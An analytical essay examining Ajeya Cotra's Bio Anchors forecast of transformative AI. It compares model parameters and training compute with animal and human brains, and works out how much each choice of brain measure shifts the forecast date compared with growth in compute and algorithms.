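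Some secondary accounts get the total wrong. Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* (2026), a retrospective by Alexander, puts the evolution anchor at 10^45 FLOP. Cotra's report gives 10^41 in both its calculation and its list of medians. The higher figure may come from an estimate by the researcher Ege Erdil, which Ahuja and Schmidt list alongside Cotra's.

Cotra doubted that developers would need nearly this much. AI systems had already learned to recognise objects and control movement with a tiny fraction of the computation evolution used. AlphaStar's whole training run used less computation than one second of evolution. Natural populations were probably far larger than necessary. Survival in the wild also depends a lot on luck, whereas a developer can test directly for the ability that matters.

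Other critics thought the figure was too low. Sempere (2022), in *A concern about the “evolutionary anchor” of Ajeya Cotra’s report*, objected that it counts the computation inside animals' brains but not the computation needed to simulate the world they evolved in. In a separate review, Jennifer Lin added that a developer would also need a way to connect the simulated brains to that world, such as bodies with senses. A commenter on Sempere's post replied that a complicated world might not be necessary, because the AI could play fairly simple games for an enormously long time.

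The compute this takes depends almost entirely on how detailed the simulated world has to be. In Ahuja and Schmidt's summary, Sempere's estimates start at 5×10^27 FLOP, which is negligible next to 10^41, while another blogger's estimate for simulating every molecule on Earth is 10^60. Ahuja and Schmidt spent about 20 hours trying to narrow this range and gave up. They point out that an estimate based on the simplest world that could produce intelligence no longer measures the compute evolution actually took.

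### An estimate from energy

Ahuja and Schmidt then tried to estimate evolution's computation from energy, which avoids having to decide which animals to include or how many synapses they had. They did this on a mentorship programme under Tegan McCaslin, who ran the survey of parrots and monkeys.

Erdil had already made a similar estimate by converting the energy Earth receives from the Sun into computation at the minimum energy set by Landauer's principle, which gave 10^45 FLOP. No animal comes close to that efficiency, so Ahuja and Schmidt used human rates instead. Converting the energy at the human brain's rate gave 6×10^40 FLOP. Using the whole body's rate, which is lower because muscles and other organs also need energy, gave 2×10^40. They treated the second figure as a better upper bound than Cotra's 10^41, reasoning that most living things process information less efficiently than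 people do.

Their summary describes the starting point as all the energy Earth receives from the Sun, but that much energy cannot have produced these figures. Earth receives sunlight at about 1.7×10^17 watts, or 1.7×10^33 joules over 10^16 seconds. A brain that performs 10^15 FLOP/s on 20 watts gets 5×10^13 FLOP from each joule, so the sunlight would power nearly 10^47 FLOP. That is about a million times more than Ahuja and Schmidt's estimate, and Erdil's figure is even further below the sunlight total.

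Perhaps they counted only the small part of the energy that living things use. That would be sensible, but the result would then depend heavily on the fraction they chose and would be hard to call an upper bound. So I would not read much into the result being within a factor of five of Cotra's total. The energy method also relies on the human brain's FLOP/s, which the nematode calculation did not use.

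The difference between 2×10^40 and 10^41 hardly matters for the forecast, because the evolution anchor has only a tenth of the weight and is already at the high end of the compute range.

### From training compute to a date

At the price Cotra assumed for 2020, the medium-horizon median of 3×10^34 FLOP would have cost 3×10^17 dollars. Karnofsky puts the cost of this kind of training at about a million trillion dollars, far more than all the wealth in the world. The forecast date is when a developer can first afford the training run. Building the model and putting it to use would take more time.

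The forum post *Red teaming Holden Karnofsky’s AI timelines* collects the results from the last part of Cotra's report:

| | Conservative assumptions | Best guess | Aggressive assumptions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probability of transformative AI by 2036 | 2% | 18% | 45% |
| Probability by 2100 | 60% | 80% | 90% |
| Median year | 2090 | 2050 | 2040 |

Cotra's own alternative assumptions therefore move the median date by 50 years. Epoch AI's *Direct Approach* criticises the model as highly complex, with so many free variables that it allows a very wide range of training compute estimates.

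The method's complexity has little effect on the median forecast. Anchors that require less compute than the medium-horizon network have 35% of the weight, and possibilities that require more also have 35%, so the median falls close to the medium-horizon estimate. Alexander found that removing all the other anchors barely changes the forecast. He wasn't sure whether this meant that the method was working or that Cotra had been lucky.

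### Yudkowsky's objection

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, rejects the whole approach. He argues that brains and AI systems use computation so differently that we can't use the amount in a brain to predict when transformative AI will arrive. The FLOP a task requires depends on the algorithm, and nobody knows what algorithm a transformative AI will use. Deep Blue and Kasparov were about equally good at chess, but nobody could have worked out one's computing speed from the other's.

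Yudkowsky also expected researchers to find new approaches that would make the calculation irrelevant. He thought that if existing methods would take until the 2050s, someone would probably find a better one first. Alexander compares this to aeroplanes, which engineers could build in 1920 but not in 1900. A forecaster can include steady improvements in algorithms as a yearly rate, but can't include an idea that nobody has had yet.

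When he considered biological anchors on their own terms, Yudkowsky placed the right anchor for training compute somewhere between a human childhood and the whole of evolution. On Cotra's figures, that is between 10^24 and 10^41 FLOP. This range spans 17 orders of magnitude, which is too wide to narrow down the date much.

Karnofsky replied that the anchors are meant to bound AI timelines rather than pinpoint them, mainly by bounding how late transformative AI is likely to be. He considers the evolution anchor very conservative, because machine learning progresses much faster than natural selection. If developers can eventually afford even that much computation, a forecaster needs a specific reason to think it won't be enough. He notes that nearly every version of the model gives a high probability of transformative AI this century.

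This is a good answer to people who expect AI to take centuries, but it doesn't really answer Yudkowsky, who expected AI sooner than Cotra did, because an upper bound is compatible with almost any early date. The bound also assumes that computation is what holds AI back. Karnofsky acknowledges that, however many chips developers have, they might struggle to set up training so that a model gets enough attempts at tasks like scientific research.

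Cotra's method has so far held up better than her date. Alexander found in February 2026 that no new approach of the kind Yudkowsky expected had appeared. AI had improved mostly through more computation and steadily better algorithms, as Cotra had assumed. But Yudkowsky was right to expect AI before the 2050s, and Alexander traces most of Cotra's error to how fast algorithms improved, which is separate from the brain estimate.

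### Cotra's revisions

In 2022 Cotra moved her median from about 2050 to about 2040 and raised her probability for 2036 to 35%.

Her main reason was that she had required too much of the model. In 2020 she had imagined one that could do almost everything a remote worker does, especially scientific research. By 2022 she thought that automating AI research would be enough, because the resulting systems could soon automate the rest. Such a model could be smaller, and it might not have to learn new skills as efficiently as a person, so it could train on short horizons. She had also underestimated by nearly ten times how much computation a dollar bought in 2020. The need for more training data moved the forecast later, but not by enough to offset these changes.

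None of these changes came from a new count of neurons or synapses. The median moved by a decade even though the brain estimate stayed the same.

Cotra's more recent forecasts rely on what AI systems can do. She now works at METR, a research organisation that measures how long the software tasks that AI can complete take a human expert. METR calls this a time horizon. It measures ability, whereas the horizon length in Bio Anchors is an assumption about training. In January, Cotra (2026) predicted that by the end of the year the best system would succeed half the time at tasks that take a person 24 hours. She gave a 10% chance that AI research would be almost fully automated by then.

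A month later, Cotra (2026) wrote in *I underestimated AI capabilities again* that her software forecasts already looked much too conservative. The best system had reached about 12 hours, and she now expected more than 100 hours by December. She kept the 10% figure for automated AI research but thought such automation much more likely within three to five years.

The same post weakens the case for the long-horizon anchor. Cotra observes that longer human projects are usually easier to divide among several people, and that very few tasks seem to inherently take a year. If so, a model might rarely need training on data points that last a year.

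Her latest published date is earlier still. *Ajeya Cotra on whether it's crazy that every AI company's safety plan is 'use AI to make AI safe'*, a summary of a 2026 interview, reports that she expects AI to surpass the best human experts at any remote computer task in the early 2030s. Bio Anchors defines its milestone by AI's effect on the world, so the two dates are not directly comparable.

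## AI models beside animal brains of similar size

Forecasters can test the link between brain size and ability before human-level AI exists. They can compare a neural network with an animal whose brain is about as large and see whether the two are about equally capable.

According to Scott Alexander's review on Astral Codex Ten, Cotra judged in 2020 that AlphaStar, DeepMind's StarCraft player, used about as much compute when running as a honeybee does and seemed about as impressive. This comparison helped her decide to assume that AI would need ten times as much computation as a brain. Alexander wrote in response, "I have no idea what this means." StarCraft players gather resources, build armies and fight each other in real time, which is so different from finding flowers that it is hard to check whether AlphaStar and a bee are equally impressive.

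### Honeybees and photographs

A better test uses a task that both AI models and animals can do. Cotra had also claimed that image-recognition networks were about as good at vision as bees and used similar amounts of compute. An intern at Open Philanthropy checked this claim using a honeybee experiment that Zhang and colleagues published in 2004.

In that experiment, a bee entered a maze, saw a sample photograph, and flew on to a chamber with four more photographs. It found sugar water only behind the one that matched. The bees practised matching identical pictures for three days, with about 80 rewarded visits each. The researchers then changed the task so the right answer was a different photograph from the same category. The categories were star-shaped flowers, round flowers, plant stems and landscapes. The bees still chose correctly about 60% of the time, when guessing would have given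 25%.

For comparison, the intern chose a network by Lee and colleagues (2019) that also has to recognise a category from one example. With five categories, it was right 72.8% of the time. The intern estimated that the bees would have scored about 55% on the same number, but thought the bees' photographs were harder to tell apart.

A honeybee has about a million neurons and a billion synapses. The intern used the middle of Carlsmith's ranges for the human brain, which are about 0.3 spikes a second at each synapse, 10 FLOP per spike and 10,000 FLOP/s for each neuron's firing decisions:

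10^9 synapses × 0.3 × 10 + 10^6 neurons × 10^4 = 1.3×10^10 FLOP/s

About a third of the bee's brain handles this kind of visual learning, and the intern guessed that a bee took five seconds to choose. This gives an estimate of 2×10^10 FLOP per choice. The intern estimated that the network used 2×10^7 FLOP per image, a thousand times less.

If AI generally had this advantage over brains, a transformative model might need only 10^10 to 10^14 FLOP/s. Using that range in Cotra's model moved her median from about 2050 to about 2035. The intern considered the result very uncertain and suggested moving the median only to 2045.

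Even that may be too much, because the compute estimate for the network looks too low. The intern had no operation count for the network, so he or she scaled one from a standard network, adjusting for depth and image size. But Lee and colleagues' network has much wider layers. A calculation from the layer sizes gives about 10^9 FLOP per image, which reduces the bee's disadvantage from a thousandfold to about twentyfold.

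The comparison also favours the network because its designers built it for this one task, whereas a bee uses the same brain to fly, navigate and forage. One reader of the study thought this alone justified cutting the network's advantage by a factor of 50. With both corrections, the bee and the network are about equal, as Cotra had claimed. The bees also learned the task from far less practice than the network, which had trained on 48,000 labelled images, although evolution may have given the bees a head start.

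### Parameters against neurons and synapses

Many informal comparisons match networks with brains by number of parameters instead of by the compute needed to run them. The result then depends on whether a parameter is counted as a neuron or a synapse. AlphaStar uses 55 million parameters when it plays, which makes it as large as 55 honeybee brains if each parameter counts as a neuron, but only about a twentieth of one if each counts as a synapse. The results differ a thousandfold because a bee has about a thousand synapses for every neuron.

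The same choice has an even larger effect when language models are compared with people. Developers have published the sizes of some large models, including three with open weights, which anyone can download. This table is based on an assumed 86 billion neurons and 2×10^14 synapses in a human brain.

| Model | Parameters | Human brains, if a parameter is a neuron | Human brains, if a parameter is a synapse | Artificial neurons |
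|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 (OpenAI, 2020) | 175 billion | 2 | 1/1,100 | 5 million |
| Llama 3.1 405B (Meta, 2024, open weights) | 405 billion | 5 | 1/500 | 7 million |
| DeepSeek-V3 (DeepSeek, 2024, open weights) | 671 billion | 8 | 1/300 | 31 million |
| Kimi K2 (Moonshot, 2025, open weights) | 1 trillion | 12 | 1/200 | 47 million |

A parameter is more like a synapse than a neuron, so the last column gives the number of artificial neurons in the layers that hold most of the parameters. Matching parameters with neurons instead would make Kimi K2 larger than any animal brain in this report, including the elephant's.

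By that count, Kimi K2 is smaller than a mouse, which has about 70 million neurons. But it has far more parameters than a mouse's cortex has synapses (about 6×10^10, from about 14 million neurons with 4,000 synapses each). The two comparisons give different results because each of Kimi K2's artificial neurons has about 21,000 parameters, about five times as many as a mouse cortical neuron has synapses.

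Kimi K2 has about as many parameters as a marmoset's cortex has synapses, assuming the monkey's neurons have about as many synapses as a mouse's. Kimi K2 can write software and answer questions about history, which a marmoset can't do, but it lacks the marmoset's ability to climb trees.

These are not the newest or strongest models, and the leading American companies don't publish the sizes of theirs. In a discussion on *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026), Vladimir Nesov guesses that Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 models use about 450 billion parameters for each token (a word or part of a word). Their total would be larger, because such models typically use only some of their parameters at a time. Even a model with 10 trillion parameters would have only a twentieth as many parameters as a human brain has synapses.

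The gap in running compute is larger still. Kimi K2 uses 32 billion of its parameters for each token, at about two FLOP per parameter. Reading at a human pace of four words a second, or about five tokens, it needs 3×10^11 FLOP/s. That is about 25 times the compute of a honeybee brain, on the intern's figures, or a three-thousandth of a human brain's if the latter is 10^15 FLOP/s. However, models often write long chains of reasoning before they answer. At 100 tokens a second, Kimi K2 would need about 6×10^12 FLOP/s, which is still below Carlsmith's range for the brain.

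### Training compute and a human lifetime

Large language models compare quite differently with people on training compute. Cotra's lifetime anchor starts from a figure of 10^24 FLOP for a person. Training a language model takes about six FLOP per active parameter per token. DeepSeek-V3 uses 37 billion parameters per token and was trained on 14.8 trillion tokens, so its training took about 3×10^24 FLOP, or three times the human figure.

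Most of the Claude models Anthropic released in 2026 took less than 10^26 FLOP to train, often considerably less, according to *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026), by Jared Kaplan, the company's chief science officer. The statement covers some models that were the most capable of their time. backslashN notes that the figure includes reinforcement learning, the later stage of training in which a model practises tasks and learns from the results.

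This table converts training compute into lifetimes, using Carlsmith's central estimate for the brain and both ends of his range.

| Model | Training FLOP | Lifetimes at 10^13 FLOP/s | Lifetimes at 10^15 FLOP/s | Lifetimes at 10^17 FLOP/s |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 | 3×10^23 | 30 | 0.3 | 0.003 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 3×10^24 | 300 | 3 | 0.03 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 4×10^25 | 4,000 | 40 | 0.4 |
| Most 2026 Claude models | under 10^26 | under 10,000 | under 100 | under 1 |

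Kaplan said "most", and Nesov thinks Anthropic's largest models, Mythos and Fable, may be among the exceptions. He considers 3×10^26 FLOP possible for Fable 5.0, which would be 300 lifetimes at the central estimate.

### What the 2026 models can do

The strongest models of 2026 often complete software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more, according to METR's November report, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and other recent models can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, according to *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026). The length of tasks the best models can complete doubles about every 3.6 months.

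The exact lengths are uncertain because METR has few very long tasks to test with. The central estimate for Claude Opus 4.6 was about 12 hours, and Cotra gives a 95% interval of 5.3 to 66 hours, though even 5.3 hours is most of a working day.

The same models do worse on tasks whose answers can't be checked automatically. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR asked models to design new tests of AI ability, and its staff judged none of the results useful. The models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

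So no animal is a good match for these models. They have perhaps as many parameters as a small monkey's cortex has synapses. They do skilled work that otherwise only humans can do, but they still lack some of the judgement of a competent researcher.

### Whether AI needs a brain-sized network

One explanation is that AI never required a network the size of a brain. Cotra's central estimate for a transformative model was 3×10^14 parameters, 300 times as many as Kimi K2 has. If far smaller models can do a week's worth of skilled programming, the estimate was probably much too high, at least for that kind of work.

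Alexander's review compares the mistake to that of a Victorian scientist who notices that the moon travels through space and concludes that people will build spaceships once they can build ships as big as the moon.

A milder version of this explanation is that AI has to match only part of the brain. The classic language regions, Broca's and Wernicke's areas, make up perhaps 6% of the cortex, or about a billion neurons. Human cortical neurons average about 7,000 to 9,300 synapses, which would give these regions at least seven times as many synapses as Kimi K2 has parameters. The two counts would match, at a trillion, if each neuron had 1,000 synapses, but that is a less accurate estimate. People also use much more of the brain than these regions to write a program or follow an argument.

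The small networks also use far more training data than people do. DeepSeek-V3 trained on more than a thousand times as much text as a person could read in 80 years, reading nonstop at 250 words a minute. People also learn from what they see, hear and do, so this comparison exaggerates the difference, but probably not enough to remove it. A network with fewer connections than a brain may compensate by training on much more data. If so, current models are not evidence that a small network could learn as efficiently as a person.

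This trade-off also helps explain why models look tiny next to a brain by parameter count but not by training compute, which grows with both parameters and data.

### Whether a lifetime is the right comparison

Some forecasters conclude that the right comparison was between training compute and the computation a brain performs over a lifetime. One point in its favor is that AI became useful for a wide range of mental work around the time training runs passed 10^24 FLOP, while the parameter comparison suggested that AI was still hundreds of times too small.

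But the lifetime figure is so uncertain that almost any outcome would have been consistent with it. Carlsmith's range for the brain implies 10^22 to 10^26 FLOP over a lifetime. GPT-3's training compute falls inside that range, and GPT-3 clearly did not match an adult human. A forecaster who expected human-level AI at one lifetime of compute could have predicted almost any year from before 2020 to after 2026.

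Models trained with similar amounts of compute also differ greatly in ability. In 2022 Astral Codex Ten argued that if the computation in a human lifetime were enough, OpenAI should have reached human-level AI by accident while making a prototype of GPT-4. Epoch AI estimates that training GPT-4, released in 2023, took about 2×10^25 FLOP, or 20 lifetimes of computation. GPT-4 could complete software tasks that take a person about five minutes. Nesov thinks Claude Opus 4.6 probably took less than 10^26 FLOP, which would be less than five times as much as GPT-4, but it can complete tasks more than a hundred times as long.

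The difference comes from better algorithms, better data and more reinforcement learning, and a count of lifetimes includes none of these. (Cotra's own lifetime anchor is in 2020 terms, so a forecaster has to adjust for better algorithms before comparing it with a 2026 model.)

Anthropic's data show how much later training can add. Its Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet models predicted text almost equally well after initial training. But they scored 130, 133 and 140 on the company's index of abilities, according to Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026). OpenAI's GPT-4.5 predicted text better than its o3 model but scored 137 to o3's 149. The evaluation settings varied, so small differences may not mean much.

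### Whether models and animals can share a scale

The remaining view is that models and animals differ too much in their abilities for any single scale to fit both. A computer needs about one FLOP to add two six-digit numbers, while a person needs a couple of seconds, during which the brain performs about 2×10^15 FLOP. Judged by arithmetic, computers use about a quadrillion times less computation than brains. The honeybee comparison gives a factor between one and a thousand, depending on the corrections. No factor can be calculated for a task that a model can't do at all, such as designing a test that METR's staff would want to use.

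Reasonable people can disagree widely about which animal an AI model matches. In 2022 OpenAI trained a network called VPT on videos of people playing Minecraft, then used reinforcement learning to improve it until it could make a diamond pickaxe, which takes a long series of steps. One forecaster rated VPT about level with a cat, based partly on its training compute. Critics replied that a cat has a general intelligence that VPT lacked, and can learn to respond to commands from a patient trainer. The forecaster answered that no amount of training would get a cat to make a diamond pickaxe, even with its brain wired into the game. VPT has about half a billion parameters, only about half the number of synapses in a honeybee's brain.

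The most convincing view of these comparisons seems to be that animal brains and language models do different jobs. Much of an animal's brain is for moving a body, finding food and learning quickly from a few dangerous mistakes, while developers train language models mainly to write, program and reason. A forecaster therefore couldn't work out how much computation programming takes from even a perfect count of a bee's synapses.

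It is less damaging to comparisons with people, because people and models do some of the same work. Forecasters can already say that software engineering doesn't require brain-sized networks. It is still uncertain whether networks this small can also develop judgement and learn efficiently, or whether those abilities depend on the brain's other 199 trillion synapses.

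## How many years the choice of measure moves a forecast

A forecaster who measures the brain badly gets the wrong compute requirement but can still get the date nearly right, because AI developers' effective compute has been growing about tenfold a year. At that rate, a tenfold error in the requirement moves the forecast by about a year.

### Converting a factor into years

Suppose developers can afford an amount C of effective compute today, and that this grows g times a year. After t years they can afford C × g^t. They reach a requirement R when C × g^t = R, which takes ln(R/C) / ln(g) years. If a different measure of the brain multiplies the requirement by k, the date moves by

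years = ln(k) / ln(g).

The shift does not depend on C or R, so two forecasters who expect the same growth should agree on how far a tenfold change in the requirement moves the date, even if they disagree by decades about when AI will arrive.

Scott Alexander's February 2026 review on Astral Codex Ten supplies two values for g. They come from John Crox, who in 2025 compared earlier forecasts with data collected by Epoch AI. Cotra's report and Tom Davidson's 2023 extension of it expected effective compute to grow 3.6 times a year. It actually grew 10.7 times a year, because physical training compute grew 3.6 times and algorithms became 3.0 times as efficient. (It is a coincidence that 3.6 turns up twice.)

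A tenfold change in the compute requirement moves the forecast by 1.8 years at the expected rate and 1.0 year at the observed rate. A thousandfold change moves it by 5.4 years at the expected rate and 2.9 years at the observed rate.

Effective compute treats a better algorithm as equivalent to more chips, so the conversion would fail if AI depended on a discovery that extra compute could not replace.

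### The effect of each change of measure

A larger brain estimate usually raises the training requirement more than proportionally. In Cotra's main formula, training compute grows as the brain estimate to the power 1.8, because a larger network also needs more data. A tenfold higher estimate makes the forecast date 3.2 years later at the expected growth rate, or 1.7 years later at the observed one. DeepMind's later finding about training data increases the exponent to 2 and the delays to 3.6 and 1.9 years.

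This table shows how many years each of the main choices in earlier sections shifts a forecast. The "proportional" columns suit Cotra's lifetime anchor, and the "power 1.8" columns suit her three neural network anchors. A minus sign means an earlier date.

| Change of measure | Brain estimate | Proportional, 3.6 a year | Proportional, 10.7 a year | Power 1.8, 3.6 a year | Power 1.8, 10.7 a year |
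|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Volume instead of neurons, scaling up from the retina | 100 times higher | 3.6 | 1.9 | 6.5 | 3.5 |
| Cortex instead of whole brain, counting neurons | 5 times lower | −1.3 | −0.7 | −2.3 | −1.2 |
| Mass instead of pallial neurons, scaling up from a macaw | 8.6 times higher | 1.7 | 0.9 | 3.0 | 1.6 |
| 10^15 synapses instead of 10^14 | 10 times higher | 1.8 | 1.0 | 3.2 | 1.7 |
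| Hodgkin-Huxley neurons instead of Izhikevich's simpler ones | 90 times higher | 3.5 | 1.9 | 6.3 | 3.4 |
| A deep network for every neuron, instead of 10^15 FLOP/s in total | 2 million times higher | 11.3 | 6.1 | 20.4 | 11.0 |

The retina row uses Moravec's very low estimate of the retina's mass. With Sarpeshkar's higher estimate, scaling by volume and scaling by neuron count give results that differ only fourfold, and the shift in the forecast at the observed rate falls to about a year, even with the extra data.

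At the observed growth rate, the choice between mass, neurons and synapses moves the date by at most 3.5 years. Only the deep-network row gives a much larger shift, which reflects disagreement about how much each neuron computes rather than about what to count.

Horizon length, the amount of experience in one training example, matters more than most of these choices. The medians of Cotra's short and long horizons differ by a factor of a million. Horizon length enters her formula only once, so it carries no extra penalty for data, but this difference still moves the forecast by 10.8 years at the expected rate and 5.8 at the observed one. Alexander thinks differences between horizons matter little when AI has twelve orders of magnitude to cross. That seems too dismissive, since the gap between the short and long horizons is six of those twelve.

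### The twenty-year error

Cotra's median date was about 2050. Alexander says that most people in the field now expect human-level AI between the late 2020s and the 2040s, and that the later dates come mainly from people who doubt current methods will produce it. If it arrives around 2030, Cotra's forecast will have been off by about 20 years.

Under the formula, the difference in growth rates accounts for about nine years of this. GPT-3 took about 3×10^23 FLOP to train in 2020, and Cotra's medium-horizon network needs 3×10^34, which is 11 orders of magnitude more. Growth of 3.6 times a year reaches that level by about 2040, and growth of 10.7 times a year reaches it by about 2031.

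Much of the rest comes from a slowdown that Cotra built into the forecast. According to Epoch AI's summary, the price of computation halves about every 2.5 years, algorithms double in efficiency every two to three years, and after 2025 spending on a training run doubles every two years until it reaches 1% of the largest economy's GDP. Together, these rates multiply effective compute by 2.4 to 2.6 a year while spending is growing, but by only 1.7 to 1.9 once it reaches its ceiling.

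A bad brain estimate alone could hardly have caused an error this large. Under Cotra's growth assumptions, with algorithms doubling in efficiency every two years, the brain estimate would have to be 1,000 to 50,000 times lower to move the date from 2050 to 2030, depending on when spending reached the ceiling. That would put the estimate at 10^12 FLOP/s at most, below the bottom of Carlsmith's range.

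### How Cotra underestimated algorithmic progress

Cotra and Davidson came close on spending and the price of computation, but they expected algorithms to improve by 30% a year, and the actual rate was 200%. This error accounts for about three-quarters of the shortfall in growth, measured in orders of magnitude. Most of the rest probably comes from the length of training runs, which both ignored. If they had corrected only their estimate for algorithms, they would have expected growth of about 8.3 times a year, and the simple calculation from GPT-3 would have given 2032. This supports Alexander's view that correcting a single parameter would have brought the forecast very close.

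Cotra's figure rested mainly on one study of image recognition by Hernandez and Brown (2020), who retrained six published networks and stopped each one when it matched AlexNet, the leading image classifier of 2012. The best network of 2019 needed 44 times less computation than AlexNet had, so the requirement had halved about every 16 months. Cotra also cited commercial software whose running time on a type of optimisation problem had halved about every 13 months over two decades.

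She then assumed slower progress than either source suggested, because researchers had been able to work directly on those narrow benchmarks but could not yet test algorithms by training a transformative model. Such a model might also need separate advances in vision, language and movement.

These were sensible reasons, but the adjustment went the wrong way. According to Alexander, later research found that measured progress can vary tenfold with the difficulty of the task, and matching AlexNet had become an easy task. Researchers had already found most of the improvements possible on that task, while the most capable models still had a lot of room to improve. The study's figure was a bigger problem than the adjustment. A halving every 16 months is an improvement of only about 70% a year, so Cotra's estimate would have been far too low even without the adjustment.

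Cotra wrote that she had spent less time on algorithmic progress than on any other main component, and in *Draft report on AI timelines*, the post that released the report, she called her numbers "very much in flux". Two years later, Marius Hobbhahn of Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, objected that the model used single values rather than probability distributions for algorithmic progress and falling prices. The model had wide ranges for horizon length and the brain's computation but almost none for the growth rates that turned out to matter most, which helps explain why it gave only about an 8% chance of transformative AI before 2030.

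### What the recalculation changed

Crox's new growth rates alone moved the date in Davidson's model only from 2040 to late 2034. Alexander writes that the model gives 2030 when Crox puts in Epoch AI's numbers, but that date also depends on a second change Crox made.

The other change was to the compute requirement. Davidson had used 10^36 FLOP for full automation with 2022 algorithms. Crox estimated that AI systems in late 2024 could already do about 2.5% of the tasks in AI research, then worked out how much additional effective compute they would need to do all of them. The result was 2×10^32 FLOP, 5,000 times less than Davidson's figure.

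So growth rates explain somewhat less of the error than Alexander suggests. The forecast was supposed to take its requirement from biology, but Crox replaced it with an estimate from existing AI systems. His 2.5% is a rough judgement, and he considered anything from 1% to 10% reasonable.

### Replies to Alexander's review

In *Open Thread 422*, Alexander relayed an objection from a reader, David Schneider-Joseph, to the allowance Cotra made for AI being less efficient than the brain. Schneider-Joseph puts the allowance at about 2.5 orders of magnitude, plus or minus one. The neural network anchors use a factor of ten and the lifetime anchor a factor of 1,000. Cotra based the allowance on comparisons such as dialysis machines with kidneys and solar panels with leaves. Schneider-Joseph objects that most of these comparisons have nothing to do with the algorithms of 2020 and would have given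 about the same answer 20 years earlier or later.

Cotra treats the requirement as correct for 2020 and then lowers it every year as algorithms improve. If the comparisons don't describe any particular year, there is no good reason to start the reductions in 2020. If algorithms improve threefold a year, starting ten years too early or too late changes the requirement by a factor of 59,000. This shifts the forecast by 4.6 years at the observed growth rate, more than any choice between mass, neurons and synapses does. Alexander found the point interesting and asked whether everyone had missed it.

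Another reader suspected that social pressure had determined Cotra's forecast in advance, and that if she had used a higher figure for algorithmic progress, she would have adjusted something else to keep the date respectable. Alexander replied that she had little freedom to choose, because the image-recognition study was the only one of its kind at the time. The reader pointed out that Cotra's 2022 revision brought the date forward by changing several other inputs, so she had room to adjust. That is true, but it is only weak evidence that she had adjusted anything to fit a date.

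Other critics disputed Alexander's claim that no new approach had appeared. Since 2024, developers have improved models by having them reason at length before answering, and the critics think this is the kind of change Yudkowsky predicted. Alexander thinks it did speed up progress, but too little to explain the error.

### A later estimate of algorithmic progress

The observed 3.0 times a year may be too low. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) combined the scores of 179 models on 38 benchmarks into one scale of capability. It then compared models within three of Meta's Llama families. Models in a family share a training method and differ mainly in size, so the comparison shows how much capability extra compute adds when the algorithms stay the same. The paper attributed the rest of the improvement in leading models to better algorithms.

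Ho and colleagues' central estimate is that the compute needed for a given capability falls about sixfold a year. Their uncertainty range runs from no improvement to fiftyfold because results differ between model families. They can't explain why the Llama 2 models imply a fourfold improvement a year and the Llama 3.1 models a twentyfold one. They also assume that better algorithms save the same proportion of compute in small and large training runs, but lacked the data to test this.

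If algorithms improve sixfold a year and physical compute grows 3.6-fold, effective compute grows about 22-fold a year. A tenfold change in the compute requirement then moves the forecast by nine months, or by between five months and 1.8 years over the whole range of uncertainty.

### If growth slows

The formula should use the growth rate near the forecast date, because that rate determines how long developers take to get the extra compute. A choice of measure that barely matters for a forecast of 2031 could therefore matter a great deal for one of 2050 if growth has slowed by then.

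Growth has already slowed a little. Epoch AI's *AI scaling* reported in October 2026 that the computing power of AI chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5 times a year since 2024, after a surge in 2023. Developers can temporarily make training runs grow faster than this by using a larger share of their chips for each run. If physical training compute also grew 2.5 times a year and algorithms improved threefold a year, effective compute would grow 7.5 times a year. A tenfold higher brain estimate would then delay Cotra's neural network anchors by 2.1 years instead of 1.7.

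A much sharper slowdown would follow if spending stopped rising and progress in chips and algorithms fell to the rates Cotra assumed. With prices halving every 2.5 years and algorithms doubling in efficiency every two, effective compute would grow by

2^(1/2.5) × 2^(1/2) = 1.32 × 1.41 = 1.87 times a year.

A tenfold higher brain estimate would then delay the forecast by 6.6 years, including the effect of the extra data required. Counting only the cortex would bring the forecast forward by 4.6 years, and scaling up from the retina by volume instead of neurons would delay it by about 13 years. If prices also stopped falling, algorithms stopped improving, and spending grew only with the economy at 3% a year, a tenfold higher training requirement would take 78 years to meet. The choice of measure could then determine whether a forecaster expected transformative AI this century.

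Nothing that drastic seems close. On Ho and colleagues' scale, the best models gain about 0.55 points a year, and better algorithms alone would still add about 0.3 if training compute stopped growing. But researchers need compute to test new algorithms, so a chip shortage would probably slow that progress too. *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025), which describes a forecasting model from the group behind the AI 2027 scenario, accounts for both this bottleneck and AI systems speeding up AI research. The second effect would speed up growth and make the choice of brain measure matter even less.

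### Forecasts that still use the brain

Epoch AI's economic model, *GATE* (2025), still bases two of its main inputs on the brain. Its default requirement for training an AI that can automate every task is 10^36.5 FLOP, taken from Cotra, with a range from 10^33 to 10^41. For running such an AI on the hardest tasks, it raises Carlsmith's 10^15 FLOP/s by one to two orders of magnitude because brains are so efficient. With its median settings, the model predicts human-level AI in 2034.

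The training requirement in *GATE* seems to have the dating problem that Schneider-Joseph raised. Cotra's figures assume the algorithms of 2020, but *GATE* measures effective compute from 2025 and mentions no adjustment for the five years between. At threefold progress a year, the adjustment would divide the requirement by about 240, which equals a little over two years of growth at the observed rate. Users can change the requirement, and the default range includes the adjusted figure.

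Davidson's model also began with a compute requirement based on Cotra's, so a user who changes only its growth rates still relies on a brain-based estimate. The AI Futures model instead extrapolates METR's measurements of the length of software tasks AI can complete, and its designers judge what length would be enough to replace a company's programmers. They think brain-based forecasts have a surprisingly good record, but that AI systems now provide better evidence of how much compute is needed.

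This method has large uncertainties of its own. Between April and December 2025, the designers pushed back their median date for full automation of coding by three to five years, mostly because they changed how they model AI's contribution to AI research. At the observed growth rate, switching from neuron count to volume when scaling up from the retina shifts a forecast by as much.
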